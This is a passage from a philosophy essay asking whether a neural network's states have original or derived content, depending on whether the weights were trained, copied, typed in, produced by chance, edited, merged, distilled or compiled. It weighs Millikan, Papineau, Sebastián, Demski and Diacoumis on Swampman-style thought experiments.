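- Copying: the manufacturer copies the numbers from the trained device to a new one.
- Typing: an engineer who has never seen the trained device works out suitable weights and types them in.
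- Chance: a faulty unit fills its memory with random values when someone switches it on. It has 1 chance in 125 of getting these.

Suppose that evolutionary teleosemantics allows original content only where natural selection has favoured something for its effects, while learning-based teleosemantics also counts training.

| Source of the weights | Evolutionary teleosemantics | Learning-based teleosemantics | Causal-role theories | Intentional stance |
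|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Derived content only, from the people who built the device | Content: training kept the weights because they told smoke from steam | Content: s responds to smoke and controls the buzzer | Minimal content: "it thinks there is smoke" predicts the buzzer, but so does the sum |
| Copying | Derived content only, for the same reason | Content: the weights are here because they worked in the original | Content: same role | Minimal content: same behaviour |
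| Typing | Derived content only, from the engineer | Derived content only: no training shaped the weights | Content: same role | Minimal content: same behaviour |
| Chance | No content from the weights' history | No content until someone keeps the device because it works | Content: same role | Minimal content: same behaviour |

The faulty unit is not quite a Swampman, because its makers meant the buzzer to warn people of smoke. As with the accidental brain implant, the signal might still get content from its consumer, here the buzzer. But this content would be derived, because people gave the buzzer its function.

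Landau and Keren report that Shea denies settled content to a newly formed Swampman but thinks he could acquire it by learning from feedback. The unit can't acquire content this way because its classifier's weights are fixed. Its owner could still test hundreds of units and install the only one that works. That unit would then be on the ceiling because its weights detect smoke, which gives it at least a short history of selection.

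### Why a copy is not a Swampman

A copied device may never have detected any smoke itself, and it matches something that has. So does Swampman, who has done nothing himself but matches Davidson. The difference is in why they match, and Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, explains why this matters. Put roughly, she holds that a thing A has the function F if it meets one of two conditions:

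1. A is a reproduction of earlier things that did F, partly because of the properties that A reproduces, and A exists because they did F.
2. A is the product of an earlier device that has the function of doing F, and that device normally does F by producing things like A.

The copied classifier meets condition 1. It has the weights 2, 1, −1 because the original had them, and the manufacturer copied the original because the original detected smoke. If training had left the original with a different haze weight, the copy would have that weight too. Millikan calls a group of things linked by such copying a reproductively established family. Swampman and Davidson do not belong to such a family. If Davidson had had another scar, the lightning would still have produced the same body, without that scar.

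Copying a list of instructions can also preserve functions in living things. Sebastián (2017), in *Functions and mental representation*, imagines a laboratory that duplicates Davidson's DNA and places it in a suitable cell. The resulting person, Dollyman, grows from copied instructions much as a new device runs on copied weights. Sebastián accepts that Dollyman's states can have content even under a strictly evolutionary theory, because his traits are copies of Davidson's.

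A copy of a model can exist because the original detected smoke, even though copying software, such as a nightly backup, duplicates bad models as faithfully as good ones. Cells also copy harmful genes as faithfully as useful ones, yet selection explains which genes are there to be copied. Training similarly explains which weights are there for the software to copy.

Suppose a copying error changes the humidity weight from −1 to 1, so that the buzzer sounds during every shower. On Millikan's account this device is a defective smoke detector, because its humidity weight descends from one that training kept for cancelling the effect of steam. A theory that considers only what the device now does could equally call it a flawless detector of "haze, or hot damp air". Millikan mainly objects that such theories can't explain what makes a defective thing defective. A broken can opener may be unable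 to open any can, and its resemblance to working ones doesn't explain why it ought to open cans. If the faulty unit had happened to produce the weights 2, 1, 1, nothing in their history would make them defective.

### Edited and merged weights

An engineer installs a trained classifier in a restaurant kitchen, where steam activates all three sensors and sets off the buzzer. She changes the humidity weight from −1 to −2, which lowers the total to 1. The haze and heat weights still have the functions they got from training, but the humidity weight now has its value because of what she intended.

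In their later post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a theory of content for AI may have to let different components acquire content through different histories. They mean systems that combine language models with memory and other tools, but the suggestion also fits a single network with a few edited weights. The classifier's sum probably still represents smoke, since the edit serves the job that training gave the sum. If the engineer keeps the new weight because it produces fewer false alarms, the weight also begins to acquire a history of success.

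Historical and functional accounts can disagree about what a model represents after extensive editing. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* notes that some features inside trained models can be manipulated locally. Suppose engineers edit a language model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Both kinds of account can say that the model now misrepresents where the tower is. Suppose the engineers then remove everything attached to the model's state for Rome and replace it with the Louvre, the Seine and everything else the model has stored about Paris. If content depends on inferential role, the state at some point comes to represent Paris instead of Rome, but if content depends on what training kept the state for, it still represents Rome and the model is wrong about almost everything there.

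The historical verdict is somewhat appealing because nobody showed the model a different city. But a tourist who read "Rome" as "Paris" could use the edited model to find her way round Paris very well, and the state's old function doesn't help explain this success.

Engineers can also merge models, for example by averaging their weights. Suppose a second device has learned to warn of mould and has the weights 0, 1, 1, so it responds to hot, damp air. Averaging these with the first device's 2, 1, −1 gives 1, 1, 0. The merged device responds only to haze and heat together, a combination that neither training process favoured. Unlike a child, who inherits each gene from one parent or the other, the merged device has haze and humidity weights that neither parent had. Although each number has a causal history, the device as a whole doesn't reproduce what made either parent successful, so it doesn't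 meet Millikan's first condition.

If engineers keep the merged device because it detects open flames well, it may then acquire that function. Merging language models is a less extreme case when the models started as the same pre-trained network, since averaging can preserve much of what they share.

### A model trained on another model's outputs

In distillation, engineers train one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Suppose the teacher is the trained smoke classifier. Only one of the 125 settings matches its outputs for every combination of readings, so a student that learns to match them perfectly must end up with the same weights.

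Training kept the student's weights because they matched the teacher's output, even when only dust was present. The student's signal may therefore represent what the teacher would do rather than whether there is smoke, the same problem that arises when a model is trained on raters' opinions. But Millikan also applies her definition to words and customs, which people reproduce by imitation. If the engineers chose this teacher because it detected smoke, the student exists because the teacher did so, and could inherit that function.

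For the small classifier, inheritance seems the better answer. If copying the teacher's numbers preserves the content "smoke", then copying its behaviour so exactly that the numbers have to match presumably preserves it too. This argument is harder to extend to large networks, where a student can imitate a teacher's answers using a different internal organisation. The student's answers might then count as reproductions, but its internal states would have to get their functions from its own training.

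### Weights compiled from a program

*Tracr* (2023) describes a way to build a transformer, the network design behind most current language models, without training it. A person writes a program in a language called RASP, and a compiler converts it into the weights of a standard transformer. One example calculates, at each point in a text, what fraction of the symbols so far are "x". *Tracr* also describes using gradient descent to compress some of the compiled networks, which gives those a short history of training.

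Millikan's second condition can give the individual weights functions even though the programmer doesn't choose them and may not know what they are. The compiler's function is to produce weights that carry out whatever program it receives, so these weights have the function of carrying out this particular program, as in the chameleon's case. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, argues that every selected-effects theory needs functions of this kind. But such functions don't make the content original if the compiler has its own function only because people intended it to.

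Compiled networks can look similar to trained ones. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the original compiled transformers contain only the parts the program needs, but that researchers have translated them into networks whose weights are distributed like trained weights. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, worked in the opposite direction, rewriting small transformers trained on algorithmic and formal-language tasks as RASP programs. They then used interventions to find a small part of each program that was enough for the task. They often recovered a simple program from networks that could handle longer inputs than those in training.

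Training and compiling could therefore plausibly produce the same program. A state in each network might then hold the fraction of x's and be used in the same way. On a learning-based theory, the trained network's state could have original content while the compiled network's state has only derived content.

Researchers have little reason to care about this difference when they test tools for studying networks. *Tracr* recommends testing them on compiled models because we already know how those models work. If a tool can find the state that holds the fraction of x's in a compiled network, we have more reason to trust it with a trained one. This suggests that what researchers are looking for doesn't depend on training, which supports Richmond's argument about the two laboratories. A historical theorist can reply that the compiled state also represents the fraction, because it was designed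 to, and that the tests aren't meant to show whether its content is original.

### Are chance duplicates only imaginary?

Papineau's 2001 reply depends on Swampman being imaginary. Millikan claimed more broadly in 1989 that anything with complicated goal-directed behaviour or "interesting" causal-role functions does in fact have a suitable history. On her view, a thing's present organisation is a reliable sign that it has functions, as red litmus paper is a sign of acid, but having functions consists in having the right kind of history.

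Sebastián tries to bring the problem closer to reality with a character called Randoman:

1. A random number generator produces a long string of 0s and 1s.
2. A computer reads each pair of digits as one of the four bases of DNA.
3. A machine builds DNA with that sequence.
4. Scientists put the DNA into a cell that can grow into a complete organism.

Almost every attempt fails, but the laws of nature allow one to produce a human-like baby, Randoman, who grows up, goes to school and gets a PhD. On a strictly evolutionary theory, Randoman lacks at least some representations. The cell evolved, but Sebastián argues that selection did not favour it for indicating anything, so it can't give Randoman's brain states that function. He compares the cell to a machine that paints from a random list of brushstrokes and happens to produce a painting identical to Picasso's *Guernica*. Even if we designed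 the machine to paint, the horse's head in its painting isn't a copy of Picasso's.

Randoman is possible but, like Swampman, not actual, so Papineau's reply covers him too. The faulty smoke classifier is different because anyone could make one. Among 10,000 faulty units, about 80 would have the weights 2, 1, −1. Networks also usually start training with random weights. If a large untrained network contained a million groups of three weights set at random in the same way as the classifier's, about 8,000 would match it by chance. Neither Papineau nor Millikan discusses this objection, which is inferred from their claims, but it suggests that chance duplicates of very simple mechanisms are common.

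A historical theorist can answer that the classifier is too simple to matter. It has the first of the five features by which Papineau recognises representation, an inner state that prompts behaviour suited to some condition. It arguably has a little of another, because three different combinations of readings set off the buzzer. But it has no range of states for different conditions, no real intermediate representations and no capacity for conditioning. This is a good reason to deny that the faulty unit represents smoke. However, the trained classifier lacks the same features, so anyone who gives this answer should deny content to both, regardless of their different histories.

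Chance duplicates quickly become rarer as systems become more complex. Thirty weights of the same kind have about 9 × 10²⁰ possible settings, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need roughly 30,000 years to try them all. Several settings might do the same job, but a chance duplicate of a system with all five of Papineau's features would almost certainly remain imaginary.

Deliberate design doesn't face these odds. Suppose engineers could one day write a program for a system with all five features and compile it directly into weights, though *Tracr*'s program for counting x's is a very long way from this. If such systems became common, systems with these features would no longer all share a history of selection or learning. Papineau could add intentional design as another source of the cluster, and representation might then be like jade, a single name for two minerals. Millikan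 mentions jade too, but she claims that having a function is not like this. She could say that engineers' intentions themselves have functions from selection and learning, so the explanation is still ultimately historical. That would keep the kind unified, but the kind would then include most of what we build.

### Historical and structural optimisation

Abram Demski, a researcher who writes about AI safety, thinks that the meaning of something is what it is optimised to reflect, and that we can choose either of two senses of "optimised". In his online post *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, a thing is historically optimised if some process, such as evolution or training, shaped it for a purpose. It is structurally optimised if assuming that it serves a purpose predicts its features well, whatever its past. Swampman isn't historically optimised when he forms, but he is structurally optimised, because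 we can predict a great deal about him by assuming that his parts are good at what human parts are for.

A drawback of choosing structural optimisation is that accidental patterns can have meaning. Gas particles constantly move into new arrangements, and somewhere in the universe some of them will presumably form "1+1=2" for a moment. One could object that we predict the gas better by assuming that its particles move at random. Demski doubts that this helps, because we may want to consider only that patch of gas at that moment, which we can predict very well by assuming that it is a meaningful message. He adds in a footnote that he isn't sure we should ignore the surroundings.

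Even if the gas means something, its pattern doesn't determine which notation it is in. If some community used "2" for the number three, the same pattern would be false in their notation. Human mathematicians' use of these symbols could settle which notation applies, but the gas has no connection with those mathematicians. Millikan similarly judges that scratches left on a rock by a glacier are not a word for green, however closely they resemble the English word "green".

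The smoke classifier raises another difficulty, because every setting of its weights is perfectly optimised for something if we can choose the purpose after seeing them. The weights 2, 1, −1 are 125 times more likely if something chose them to detect smoke than if they are random. This is true even of the faulty unit, so all four devices are structurally optimised for detecting smoke. But the setting 1, 1, 0 is just as well suited to detecting haze together with heat, and 2, 1, 1 is perfect for its own odd task. For Swampman, Demski limits the choice of purpose to ordinary biological ones. The classifier has none, and if we choose smoke because people want such devices to detect it, we are relying on facts about its makers or users.

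Demski also considers whether the philosopher who invented Swampman historically optimised him after all. Someone who searches the universe for gas that spells out a true equation has likewise selected it from countless other arrangements. But this search explains only why we are talking about that gas, not why it exists or has that shape. By contrast, when the owner tries hundreds of faulty units and installs the only one that works, her choice explains why those weights are on her ceiling.

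### Acquiring content and having it

James Diacoumis suggests another compromise. He thinks that a system normally acquires content through evolution or training, but that having content consists in the present causal role of its states. Similarly, people usually become strong through exercise, but being strong depends only on what their muscles can do now. A burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, whereas on this view a state could have content without a history of selection.

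Diacoumis thinks he can accept that Swampman has thoughts without accepting that the gas means anything. Swampman has mechanisms that produce inner states in response to his surroundings and others that use those states to guide his actions. The gas has neither. If someone later reads the equation, the content is in the reader, and the gas is only what Diacoumis calls an "empty vehicle".

This is a better treatment of the gas than Demski's, but it has trouble with writing. A diary that nobody can now read has no present consumer, like the gas, yet it arguably keeps its content, whereas an identical pattern of stains would have none. Diacoumis could limit his view to inner states and let texts get their content from their past. Weights saved on a disk would then pose no problem, since nothing needs to have content until a device loads them and starts producing signals.

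His view treats the classifier the same way whatever the source of its weights, because in each case the sensors and weights produce a signal and the buzzer uses it. In practice this makes it a functional account, in which history explains only why most systems with content have that content. The view therefore also has to explain, without history, why the buzzer's response to dust is an error.

Diacoumis himself worries that more than one consumer could fit the same process. Suppose someone connects the classifier's signal to an extractor fan as well as the buzzer. The buzzer is useful only when there is smoke, but the fan is useful whenever there is haze. When dust sets off the signal, both consumers use it, and it is false if it means "smoke" but true if it means "haze". Diacoumis could say that the signal has both contents, or that it has no definite one. A historical theorist can ask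 what the training program rewarded. If it scored the device only on whether there was a fire, the signal means smoke, and connecting a fan years later doesn't change that.
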